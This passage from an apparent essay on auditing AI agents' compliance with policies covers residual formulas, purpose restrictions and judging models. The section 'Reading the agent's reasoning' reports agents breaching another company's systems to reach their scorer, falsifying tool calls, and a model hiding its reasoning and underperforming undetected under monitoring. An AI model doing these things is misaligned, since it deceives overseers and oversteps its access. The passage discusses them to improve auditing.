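The logic specifies the last atom's place in the rule but does not define the atom. DeYoung and colleagues call such atoms uninterpreted and rely on people to decide whether they are true. They could not omit this one, because the clause would then let a hospital send the police the records of any patient who had died.

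Later events don't settle this atom either, because the clause depends on what the hospital suspected at the time. A hospital that suspected poisoning satisfied it even if the post-mortem found a heart attack. A program could read a tick-box marked "I suspect a crime", but the box is a proxy, since it shows only that somebody ticked it. The hospital would also have to decide whose suspicion counts if a nurse is worried and the consultant is not.

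Whether a program can check the atoms about content and purpose depends on how the hospital keeps its messages. According to DeYoung and colleagues, all the HIPAA clauses depend on knowing what a message contains, and no program can reliably work this out from free text. In one example in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) assume that the sender tags each message with the patient's name, the kind of information and the purpose. A program can read the tags, but they may not match the contents. If an AI agent sends the messages, it would probably write the tags too, and a mislabelled message would pass the check.

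### A formula that shrinks

An audit log records disclosures and related events, much like a trace that covers a whole organisation. It is rarely complete, so Garg and colleagues mark each atom as true, false or unknown. An atom may be unknown because it calls for judgement, concerns the future, depends on a record held by another department, or describes an event that nobody recorded.

Their algorithm, `reduce`, takes a log and a formula. It replaces each atom with "true" or "false" if the log shows which it is, and keeps the unknown atoms. It then shortens the result using ordinary logic, because "true and X" is the same as X, "false and X" is false, and "true or X" is true. The shortened formula is called the residual formula.

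Here is an invented log with three events. On Monday morning a hospital sends Ms Ito's test results to Dr Lund with the label "treatment". On Monday afternoon it registers the death of Mr Hale. On Tuesday it sends Mr Hale's admission notes to Sergeant Ortiz with the label "death notice". Suppose that the hospital may disclose information only for treatment or under the clause on suspicious deaths, and that it uses a fixed list of purpose labels. Leaving out the atoms that are true of every message, each disclosure must satisfy

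`(doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ (police ∧ died ∧ notice ∧ suspicion)`

| Atom | Ms Ito's results | Mr Hale's notes |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor*: the recipient is the patient's doctor | true | false |
| *treatment*: the label is "treatment" | true | false |
| *police*: the recipient is a police officer | false | true |
| *died*: the patient had died | false | true |
| *notice*: the label is "death notice" | false | true |
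| *suspicion*: the hospital suspected a crime | unknown | unknown |

For Ms Ito, the first bracket is true, so the whole formula is true. Nobody has to consider whether the hospital suspected that a crime had killed her. For Mr Hale, the first bracket is false and the second reduces to *suspicion*. The log has settled ten of the twelve atoms, and one of the two unknowns has dropped out. The residual formula is

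`suspicion(Hale) ∧ (every other disclosure satisfies the rule)`

An auditor now has one question for the doctor who handled Mr Hale's case. If the answer is yes, only the part of the formula about other disclosures remains, and the program checks it against next week's log. If the answer is no, the formula is false, and no later event can make it true.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that the residual formula contains only atoms that the log leaves unknown. They also prove that, however the log grows, the residual formula has the same truth value as the original. The proof assumes that new entries never contradict old ones. If a clerk registered Mr Hale's death by mistake and later corrected the entry, the hospital would have to run the audit again from the original formula.

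A program can't check a rule about "every message" by going through all possible messages, because there are infinitely many. Garg and colleagues therefore require each "for every" to carry a condition that a program can use to list the relevant cases, such as "for every message that the hospital sent". That condition can't contain an atom that needs human judgement. The rule "If the customer seems vulnerable, offer a human" breaks this requirement because a program can't list the customers who seem vulnerable. The bank can rewrite it as "In every call, either the agent offers a human or the customer doesn't seem vulnerable". The program then passes every call in which the agent made the offer and leaves the rest for people to judge. If the agent offers a human in 200 of 1,000 calls, somebody has to decide whether the customer seemed vulnerable in each of the other 800.

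Garg and colleagues' worked example combines a rule with a standard, as Montana's later speed law does. A hospital must answer a patient's request for her records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Alice asks on day 3, and Bob from the records department replies on day 11. The program can verify that Bob works in the right department and met the deadline. Three questions remain: whether his message really contains Alice's record, whether a reply was infeasible on day 3, and whether it was infeasible on day 7, the only logged time in between. If the log had 400 entries between the request and the reply, the residual formula would contain 400 atoms about feasibility, although a sensible auditor would consider them together.

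### How much a program could settle

Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every atom in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and at least 80% of the atoms in another 24. In the other 43, just over half, it would settle a smaller share. DeYoung and colleagues had classified the same clauses by the human effort each disclosure would need. They classified 17 as needing none. They estimated that 47, including those 17, need at most a little work from a trained non-expert, and that the other 37 need substantial work from medical or legal experts. Both teams worked out these figures from the clauses, and neither measured them on a real hospital's records.

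DeYoung and colleagues expect 17 clauses to need no effort, but this depends on changes to how the organisation works. A legal expert can approve a standard notice once, after which a program only has to recognise it. An information desk that can see only directory information can't disclose anything else. Like the buttons and templates that would settle much of the airline's policy, these measures have to be designed and maintained.

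The share of atoms that a program settles can make a clause look easier to automate than it is. With reliable tags and purpose labels, a program can settle five of the six atoms in the clause on suspicious deaths, or 83%, which would put the clause above the 80% mark. Yet DeYoung and colleagues give it as an example of a clause that needs an expert. The sixth atom determines whether a report is proper or a breach of privacy, and running the program makes that atom no easier to judge.

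The figures also look better because DeYoung and colleagues left out sections that impose "abstract, non-operational demands", such as a duty to develop standards for keeping customer records secure. The 84 clauses are therefore the part of the rule that suits logic best. An operating policy is not filtered this way and may include "use good judgement" next to a refund limit.

However, a count of clauses is a poor guide to the daily workload. A hospital probably discloses information for treatment hundreds of times for each death it reports as suspicious. If the most common disclosures fall under the clauses that need the least human judgment, a program could settle most of the logged disclosures even though it can fully settle only a fifth of the clauses.

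The program's speed is unlikely to be a problem. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the conference version of Garg, Jia and Datta's work, describes an implementation that checked simulated logs against HIPAA and was "fast enough to be used in practice". Simulated logs are probably tidier than a hospital's, and the claim doesn't cover the time people need to answer the questions the program leaves to them.

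### The price of the remaining questions

Suppose a hospital makes 2,000 disclosures a week, and a person would need five minutes to check each one, or about 167 hours in total. The program clears 1,800 of them. Another 180 need a two-minute check of their purpose, and 20 need half an hour from an expert. That comes to 16 hours, of which the 20 expert cases take 10. (All these figures are invented.)

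A rule that consists mostly of judgement gains far less from being put into logic. The formula for "Make a reasonable effort to reach the customer before closing the case" has only two atoms, and only one of them, whether the agent closed the case, can be checked from the log. If the retailer closes 2,000 cases, somebody still has to read 2,000 traces to judge whether the effort was reasonable. The formula saves only the time that would have been spent on cases that are still open.

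Garg and colleagues prove that the residual formula is equivalent to the original, but a person's answers may still be wrong. If an auditor answers each question correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all three answers about Alice's request are correct 73% of the time. Auditors may also disagree, and the method has no way to represent a dispute between them. Once someone records an atom as true, it stays true for every later audit.

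Narrow questions make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two auditors who reach different verdicts on a whole disclosure may not know why, but if both answered the same three questions, they can see that they differ only on whether a reply was feasible on day 7. The hospital can then write guidance on that point, or give a sample of such questions to two people and count how often they agree.

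The timing of the questions matters too. DeYoung and colleagues argue that a hospital can't always stop a doctor in an emergency to ask for a justification, so the system should assume that unsettled atoms are true and check them afterwards. Garg and colleagues designed their algorithm for audits, and it can check events as they happen only if the policy has no subjective atoms and no future duties. For a company's AI agent, assuming that unsettled atoms are true is reasonable when somebody can reverse the action, such as a booking. It is riskier for a disclosure, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

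### The same remainder in agent systems

Some agent systems from 2025 and 2026 also leave questions that their formal rules can't settle. Anand and colleagues' travel system is the closest match. A language model takes the place of the hospital's expert by labeling the facts for the system's formulas, and it does this before the booking goes through. Xiao and colleagues' pending duties and Hong and colleagues' "unknown" verdicts correspond to atoms that `reduce` would leave unsettled, the duties because they concern the future and the verdicts because the log lacks the evidence.

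Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard doesn't divide the work this way, because its model decides everything at once. If a program had first evaluated what it could of the policy against the airline's records, it would have caught the gift card with too low a balance and left the model to judge only whether the customer had agreed. The model could still have rejected a clear confirmation over its wording, because the program would have left that judgment to it.

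## Rules that turn on purpose or intent

Many rules in operating policies depend on purpose or intent. Some depend on what the customer intends, such as "If the user is attempting fraud, end the conversation." Others depend on the agent's own purpose, such as "Use records only for treatment" or "Do not try to talk the customer out of cancelling." A program that audits a hospital's disclosures by reading the label "treatment" on a message relies on the judgment of whoever wrote the label.

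### What the customer intends

Suppose a woman tells a retailer's agent that her £300 phone never arrived and asks for a refund. An honest customer and a thief would type the same message. She is one or the other, but the trace doesn't show which, so the obstacle is missing evidence. The agent may be able to find some of that evidence, such as the courier's photograph of the delivery or a record of her earlier claims. As with the customer who "seems vulnerable", an evaluator can fairly judge only whether the agent looked for evidence and responded sensibly to what it found.

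The retailer can also take intent out of the rule. It might refund a missing parcel unless the courier has a photograph of the delivery, and pass a customer's third claim in a year to a colleague. This rule would refuse an honest customer whose parcel was photographed on the wrong doorstep, and a thief could get two refunds before a colleague reviewed a claim. Many retailers would accept those errors, since the decision concerns £300 and the honest customer can appeal.

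Other rules concern what the user will do with the agent's answer, which the agent cannot look up. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, mention that ChatGPT's developers programmed it to refuse prompts "intended to defame or harm someone's reputation". A request for a list of a politician's crimes could come from a biographer or from someone preparing a smear. Ayres and Balkin would leave the human user under the ordinary law of intent but treat the program as an agent without intentions.

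### An action as part of a plan

To check a rule about an agent's purpose, someone must first define what makes an action "for" one purpose and not another. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) give a definition precise enough to program in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. They distinguish "only-for" rules, such as Bank of America's requirement that employees access customer information for business purposes only, from "not-for" rules, such as Yahoo!'s promise not to use the content of emails for marketing.

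Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends her record to his practice. HIPAA allows the disclosure if he made it to reach a diagnosis, but not if he made it for the fee.

On their account, an action is for a purpose when the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the plan fails. A physician who sends a record to a specialist for a test has sent it for treatment even if the test fails. The action must also contribute to the purpose. If the X-ray already shows the fracture clearly, sending the record is redundant, because the physician could reach the same diagnosis without it. But the action need not be the only way to achieve the purpose. If either an MRI scan or the specialist's test would give a diagnosis, whichever the physician chooses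 is for treatment.

To make this computable, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. The value of taking action a in state s is

`Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)`

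Here r is the immediate score, t is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best plan from there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Someone who plans only for treatment always takes an action with the highest Q and stops when nothing more can be gained.

The audit algorithm checks the log one action at a time. If an action has a lower Q than the best one available, or if it adds nothing and the person could have stopped, the log does not fit a plan for that purpose.

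### One log, two purposes

In the paper's hospital example, the physician can make a diagnosis directly from 90% of X-rays. The other 10% are unclear, and he has to send them to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 for treatment. The paper doesn't specify a discount factor, so this example uses γ = 0.9.

If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis and is worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12, or 8.64, and giving up is worth nothing. A physician who plans only for treatment therefore sends the record only when the X-ray is unclear.

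Now suppose he cares only about money, and his practice earns a fee, scored as 9, when it delivers a diagnosis. With a clear X-ray, sending the record is worth 8.1 and diagnosing in the hospital is worth nothing. With an unclear X-ray, sending the record is worth 6.48. He therefore sends it whether or not the X-ray is clear.

| What the log shows | Fits treatment? | Fits profit? | Verdict on "only for treatment" | Verdict on "not for profit" |
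|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray, immediate diagnosis | Yes | No | Inconclusive | Obeyed |
| Clear X-ray, record sent, diagnosis | No | Yes | Broken | Inconclusive |
| Unclear X-ray, record sent, diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Unclear X-ray, nothing further | No | No | Broken | Obeyed |

The third log fits both purposes. It may be complete and accurate in every detail, and the auditor still can't tell which physician produced it. (The paper pays the fee for sending the record, which doesn't quite work. By its own definitions, a physician who wanted only that fee would stop once he had sent the record, so the diagnosis at the end would be redundant and the log would not fit profit. Paying for the completed diagnosis repairs the example.)

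The audit can show that somebody broke an only-for rule but never that he obeyed it, because some other purpose would nearly always have led to the same actions. For the same reason, it can show that somebody obeyed a not-for rule but never that he broke it. Tschantz and colleagues say that the physician has "tenable deniability" and advise auditors to concentrate on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no permitted one, like the second row. They don't think the gap matters much, since a physician whose log fits treatment is at least doing the right things, perhaps for the wrong reasons. That is a fair answer for the patient in the third row, who needed the test, but a physician acting for the wrong reasons might also order it for a later patient whose X-ray is clear.

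The fourth row shows a different weakness. The physician may have forgotten, but the audit finds a violation because forgetting is not an optimal plan. Tschantz and colleagues concede that their model holds people to unrealistically high standards. Once the model of the hospital is fixed, the audit is a trace predicate, but the rule it checks is "Act as an ideal planner for treatment would". This proxy wrongly flags physicians who forget and can miss those who act out of greed.

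The audit also relies on the physician's own log for whether the X-ray was unclear. If he exaggerates, an auditor can detect it only across many traces, as with violations of the rule about treating similar customers alike. If one X-ray in ten is unclear, 200 patients should produce about 20 referrals, and 45 would almost never occur by chance.

### What people take "purpose" to mean

Earlier methods for enforcing purpose rules mostly assumed that somebody had already labelled actions with their purposes. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) likewise argues that purposes are usually identifiers without a meaning. It adds a check on whether the purpose can still be achieved, which catches labels that no longer make sense. The planning account is stricter and requires that the person acted in order to achieve the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues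 tested whether ordinary readers require this too.

Researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and kept 187 responses after removing participants who had misread the scenarios. In the scenarios, a hospital's policy allowed it to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating her, and a case worker shared a record. The four versions differed in what he planned and what resulted.

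| The case worker's only goal | Did the specialist succeed? | Said he obeyed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treating the patient | No | 95% |
| Reducing the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% |
| Reducing the hospital's costs | No | 17% |

The case worker's plan affected participants' judgments far more than the result did. Most thought the case worker had broken the policy even when the patient got better. This is good evidence of what readers think such a policy promises, though Tschantz and colleagues note that mentioning plans in the scenarios may have led participants to think about them. The scenarios also stated the case worker's goal, so participants didn't have to infer it, as an auditor would.

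The planning account is more useful for writing rules than for judging people. Tschantz and colleagues ran their algorithm on simulated logs of physicians' choices in a regional organisation that pools medical records. A physician with a free hour can read the record of someone who may one day be his patient, or study general medical literature that would help him treat everyone. If a given patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming to him, reading her record is for the purpose of treatment only if it would improve her care about 9,700 times as much as studying would improve each patient's. That is hard to imagine, so managers could forbid physicians to read a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to seek care. A company could give an AI agent a checkable version, such as "Open a record only if the patient has an appointment within 30 days." The company then reasons about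 purpose once, before anyone acts, as Kaplow's definition of a rule requires.

Even this method needs a small model. When the physician's memory covers only his last three actions, there are 16,250 states, and a single audit took between four and 70 minutes on an ordinary laptop of the time. By the paper's formula, a memory of ten actions would need more than 100 trillion states. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the account from actions to the use of information, with a model in which the planner can't see the whole state. That suits privacy policies better, since they usually restrict what people do with information, but it doesn't make the model any smaller. A customer-service conversation has no obvious list of states to model.

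### Reading the agent's reasoning

Physicians don't usually write down that they are sending a record for the fee, but many language models write out their reasoning, which developers call the chain of thought, before they act. This text looks like the evidence of purpose that the planning account lacks.

The largest published attempt to use it this way is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark began exchanging messages, and some 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning. They had language models read the transcripts of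 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour and tag each agent's apparent motives.

For 97 of the 100, the tags included getting information about, or access to, the program that scored their tasks. For 89 they included finding task solutions or other agents' records, for 66 a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and for 21 helping other agents. The models labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive of about 60 agents. METR warns that it didn't have time to check the tags carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

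These results would make a purpose rule harder to enforce. The counts for the seven kinds of tag total 367, or nearly four motives per agent. A rule that allows an action only for a given purpose is broken by any improper motive, but it is unclear whether an agent breaks "Do not do this for profit" if profit was the third of its four motives. METR also found that agents often had no clear account of how the intrusion would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. The planning account gives little guidance on an action that belongs to no particular plan.

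Judging models assigned the motive tags, and such models make errors. In a footnote that a reader quotes on LessWrong's page for the report, METR describes a model whose account of one agent's conduct failed to make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. Some agents also tampered with the record, and METR found small-scale falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and according to METR they wanted to fool the automated scorer. That finding about motive determines whether they broke a rule against trying to deceive their supervisors, but not whether they broke a rule against altering their logs.

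Reasoning text is better evidence of what an agent had noticed than of why it acted. Many of the agents wrote that the intrusion was outside their assigned task, which is good evidence that this information was available to them, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. A stated reason is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action that has some other cause.

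The absence of an incriminating reason in a model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence of its intent than a stated reason, and it is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, but concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding from the model's system card, that merely telling Astra a monitor is present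 can make it write disproportionately short reasoning.

Searching an agent's reasoning for a forbidden motive is a weaker audit when the model often leaves its motives out. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives 10% of its goodwill discounts for a forbidden reason, to head off a complaint, and that its reasoning never mentions that reason when the discount is proper. If the model writes the reason down in 80% of the improper cases, finding no mention of it lowers the chance that a discount was improper from 10% to about 2%. If the model writes it down in only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 7%. A written admission is equally strong evidence in both cases. Developers who train a model until its reasoning passes such a check may also teach it to leave out the words that the check looks for.

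### Running the agent again

The two physicians in the example behave identically when the X-ray is unclear and differently when it is clear. An auditor can't give a real physician the same patient with a clearer X-ray, but an evaluator can run nearly the same test on an agent by replaying the conversation with one fact changed.

In the discount example, the evaluator reruns a conversation about a late delivery 100 times with the customer's threat to complain and 100 times without it. If the agent offers a discount in 38 runs with the threat and 6 without, the threat accounts for about 32 of the 38. A third version, in which the customer is just as upset but doesn't mention complaining, helps rule out distress as the cause.

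This gives "in order to head off a complaint" a meaning that doesn't require the agent to have a mind or depend on what it wrote about itself. But the test measures a tendency, so the evaluator can't tell whether a particular discount was among the six that the customer would have received anyway. The test can therefore grade an agent but can't settle a dispute about a single trace. The replay also has to be realistic, since an agent may behave differently if it detects a test.

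### Whether to attribute intentions at all

Lawyers have to settle questions of intent in individual cases, and they disagree about how. Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that current AI agents do not have intentions the way humans do, so people who act through them could escape liability that depends on intention. They propose two remedies that courts already use for people and companies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and hold the people who design and deploy the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

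Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why a defendant's state of mind matters in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats understood that his words were threatening, because a stricter law would deter other people from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and is not deterred by fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the protection of a test based on state of mind.

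*Operational Agency* (2026) agrees that a non-sentient system can't have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most crimes require. Others think the law can attribute mental states based on how a system functions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that agents have goals in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not it feels like anything to have those goals. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

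Nay's company, Norm Ai, has tried to measure this. Its *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports that experts gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku an average "intentionality" score of 7.39 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 9.48, based on signs such as autonomy and persistence towards a goal. Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if its scores are sound, they measure how purposeful an agent's conduct looks, whereas a rule such as "only for treatment" depends on which purpose the agent had.

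Both sides ascribe intentions to programs, as Ayres and Balkin do in their first remedy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises Ayres and Balkin for this, on the ground that software that acts like an agent need not be one in law. The two sides disagree mainly about side effects. Ayres and Balkin presume that a program intends everything it could foreseeably cause, whereas a functional test counts only the results its behaviour was directed at, which the replayed conversations could help to show. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds the same presumption in European law and calls the reasoning circular, because it infers the developer's intention from the fact that the outcome was foreseeable.

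The presumption is a sensible way to make companies pay for harm, but it is much less suitable where intent is what makes the conduct wrong. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses deception as its example. Deceiving somebody ordinarily means stating something false, knowing it is false, and intending the other person to believe it. A test based on what a reasonable actor would do leaves out that intent.

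### What a reasonable agent would know

A company could apply Ayres and Balkin's second remedy to its operating policy by replacing "Do not intend X" with "Do not do what a reasonable agent would know causes X." A reviewer can then judge compliance from the trace, by looking at what the agent had been told and what it had looked up. Reasoning text also becomes more useful, because the reviewer is now asking about knowledge instead of intent. But the new rule is a standard, so no trace predicate can check it, and it doesn't always forbid the same conduct as the old one.

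| Original rule | Objective version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive customers | Say nothing that a reasonable agent would know leaves a false impression | Honest carelessness now counts as a violation |
| Use records only for treatment | Do not share a record if a reasonable agent would know that it can't help treatment | Sharing for a bad reason passes if it could also help |
| Do not try to talk customers out of cancelling | Say nothing that a reasonable agent would know makes cancelling less likely | The agent can no longer mention a cancellation fee |

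The first substitution is probably an improvement, since a misled customer suffers the same loss either way. The second gives up something people care about, because it would count the case worker who shared a record to save money, and happened to get the patient treated, as compliant. In the survey, 71% of participants thought that case worker had broken the policy.

The third substitution fails because a rule about foreseeable effects can't distinguish an agent's purpose from an incidental effect. A customer who is about to lose £180 needs to know it, and telling her will make her less likely to cancel. The original rule allowed the agent to tell her because the purpose was to inform her and the effect on her decision was incidental. Adding "unless the customer needs the information" fixes the problem but introduces another standard. Tschantz and colleagues' idea of redundancy makes that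 standard easier for reviewers to apply. Mentioning the £180 once informs her. If she says she knows about it and the agent mentions it twice more, the repetition adds nothing to her understanding and makes sense mainly as an attempt to keep her.

Reviewers then have to agree on what a reasonable agent would know. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss this question for agents designed to obey the law. They cite research in which language models resembled human jurors when judging negligence, including by giving more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. They also report doubts about whether human behaviour is the right standard for agents. If an agent has just read a customer's whole file, the fact that a busy clerk would have missed a detail is a weak excuse for the agent missing it.

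Sometimes the company can avoid both questions by removing the agent's choice. If a fixed table sets the goodwill discount by the number of days a parcel is late, the agent can't offer one to head off a complaint. For cancellations, the system can show the fee once in standard wording and block retention offers unless the customer asks for one. A program can check both arrangements, but only the table removes the question of purpose completely, because the agent still writes the rest of the cancellation conversation. The company also loses some flexibility, since a customer who would have switched to a cheaper plan won't hear about it unless she asks.

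## Vague rules applied by judging models

A company can have a judging model decide whether an agent broke a vague rule, such as "Say nothing that a reasonable agent would know leaves a false impression." The model can read every trace, which human reviewers rarely can. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much models agree with each other and with people about vague rules, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters asked.

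### Five judges and 56 rules

Some developers train a model on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude and reworded each as a requirement on a single response. They showed five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, and Llama 3.3) real conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked whether each response complied.

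For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Even if each model departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, independently of the others, the five would split in half of all conversations. But for two rules they split in more than 85% of conversations, compared with the 94% expected if each model had tossed a coin. One of these rules requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. The other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

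The verdicts on equality were probably not random. When He and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2.5, twelve different instructions on how to interpret that rule, its verdicts barely changed, and the rule ranked among the five most stable of the 56. Qwen2.5 therefore applied the rule consistently, and the other models probably did too, but with different interpretations. A company that tested only one judge this way would count the equality rule among its safest.

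Much of the disagreement may also come from whether a rule applies at all, rather than from vague words. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets a correct formula. The response doesn't recognise a right to equality, so read literally it breaks the rule, but most people would say the rule doesn't apply to spreadsheets. He and colleagues point out that constitutional training doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies. In the refund formula, the clause that passes runs without a refund makes this check. An evaluator who uses a judging model can do the same by asking the model whether the rule applies before asking whether the agent obeyed it.

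Courts limit disagreement by following conventions about how to read a law, and He and colleagues gave the models twelve instructions based on such conventions. Two correspond to the main schools of legal interpretation, one reading a law narrowly by its words and the other broadly by its purpose. The other ten come from more specific legal maxims. Without any instruction, the models leaned towards broad readings for most rules and narrow ones for a few.

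In a test on 5,000 conversations, giving all the models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that had divided them most, but the effect varied a lot by rule. Most instructions helped with "minimize assumptions about the user", but for the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve removed more disagreement than it introduced. Restricting the permitted readings can therefore increase disagreement in practice, contrary to He and colleagues' claim. It can also do so in theory. If ten judges say yes and two say no, a restriction that leaves one judge on each side turns a clear majority into a tie.

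### Rewording a rule until the judges agree

A company could instead change the rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

`H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)`

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Eleven judges against one gives 0.41.

This experiment used Qwen2.5 under twelve different instructions as its twelve judges, and covered the five rules on which they disagreed most. A smaller model proposed new wordings for these rules, and the selection favoured those that lowered entropy on difficult conversations. The resulting wordings were then tested on 5,000 other conversations.

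| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "must discourage and oppose" | "must not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "must respect" | "must not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "must respect" | "must not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
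| Threats to humanity | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy would be 0.413 if every conversation had one dissenter, and 0.033 if about 8% of conversations had one dissenter and the rest were unanimous.

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. The spreadsheet answer does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, but it plainly doesn't promote it. The revision settles most cases by no longer requiring a response to take a stand. This changes the rule, since a neutral encyclopaedia entry on slavery passes the new version and arguably fails the old one. (The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two versions.) Still, most of the seven people whom He and colleagues consulted thought that the revisions in the table mostly preserved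 the original meaning.

Other revisions were worse. One method prompted the smaller model for ten rewordings per round and kept whichever produced the least disagreement among the judges. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The reviewers rejected this method's revisions overall and preferred those from a model that the researchers had trained with a reward for changing few characters. That reward is a crude safeguard, because adding the word "not" changes few characters but can reverse a rule's meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments don't guarantee that a rule still means what its author intended.

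### Judging as ordinary people do

"Reasonable" often means reasonable in the judgment of ordinary people, so a good judging model might be one that gives the verdicts they would. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on human judgment, using language models as the subjects. One experiment included seven models and the others eight, among them GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium. He asked each question in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. In the main version, the model in each session played an invented person with a given age, education and political leaning.

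Arbel mostly tested how changing one fact in a story affected the answers. In the negligence experiment, someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. The stories vary how many people normally take the precaution and whether it is cheap enough to be worth taking. In the consent experiment, a customer buys a product only to earn reward points, and the shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points.

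| Change in the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 points more negligent (21-point scale) | 9.71 points more |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 points more negligent, which could be chance | 4.41 points more |
| The lie concerns the points, not the product | 0.85 points more important to the customer (7-point scale) | 1.40 points more |
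| The same change | 1.04 points more consent | 0.35 points more |

The models' answers moved in the same direction as people's every time, even where the result is odd. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet thought he had consented more. Seven of the eight models reproduced this pattern for consent. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the only model to give more weight to cost than to common practice in the negligence experiment. GPT-5 Chat did not reproduce the consent pattern in the version without invented people. The original studies appeared in 2020 and 2021, so the models' training data may have included the results, although Arbel argues that measuring changes between separate sessions makes memorised answers less useful.

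The size of the effects matters more for grading than their direction, because a judge has to decide which side of a line a case falls on. On a seven-point scale, people rated the consent of the customer whom the assistant had deceived about points at 4.72 on average, just above the midpoint of 4. The models rated it at 2.42. An evaluator using the midpoint as the cut-off would record consent based on the people's ratings and no consent based on the models', though both responded to the lie in the same direction. Arbel similarly concludes that models identify what matters to people better than how much it matters.

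The third experiment concerned a $2.99 fee that a salesman had denied but the small print allowed. Like the human respondents, all eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent, and lowest on fairness. Five models gave ratings closer to ordinary people's than to those of respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools, but chance alone would often produce at least that many. Mistral Medium, which came closest to ordinary people on negligence, was closer to the law school respondents here. A retailer that picks a judging model because it matches people on one kind of case therefore can't assume it will match them on another.

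### A standard that turns into a number

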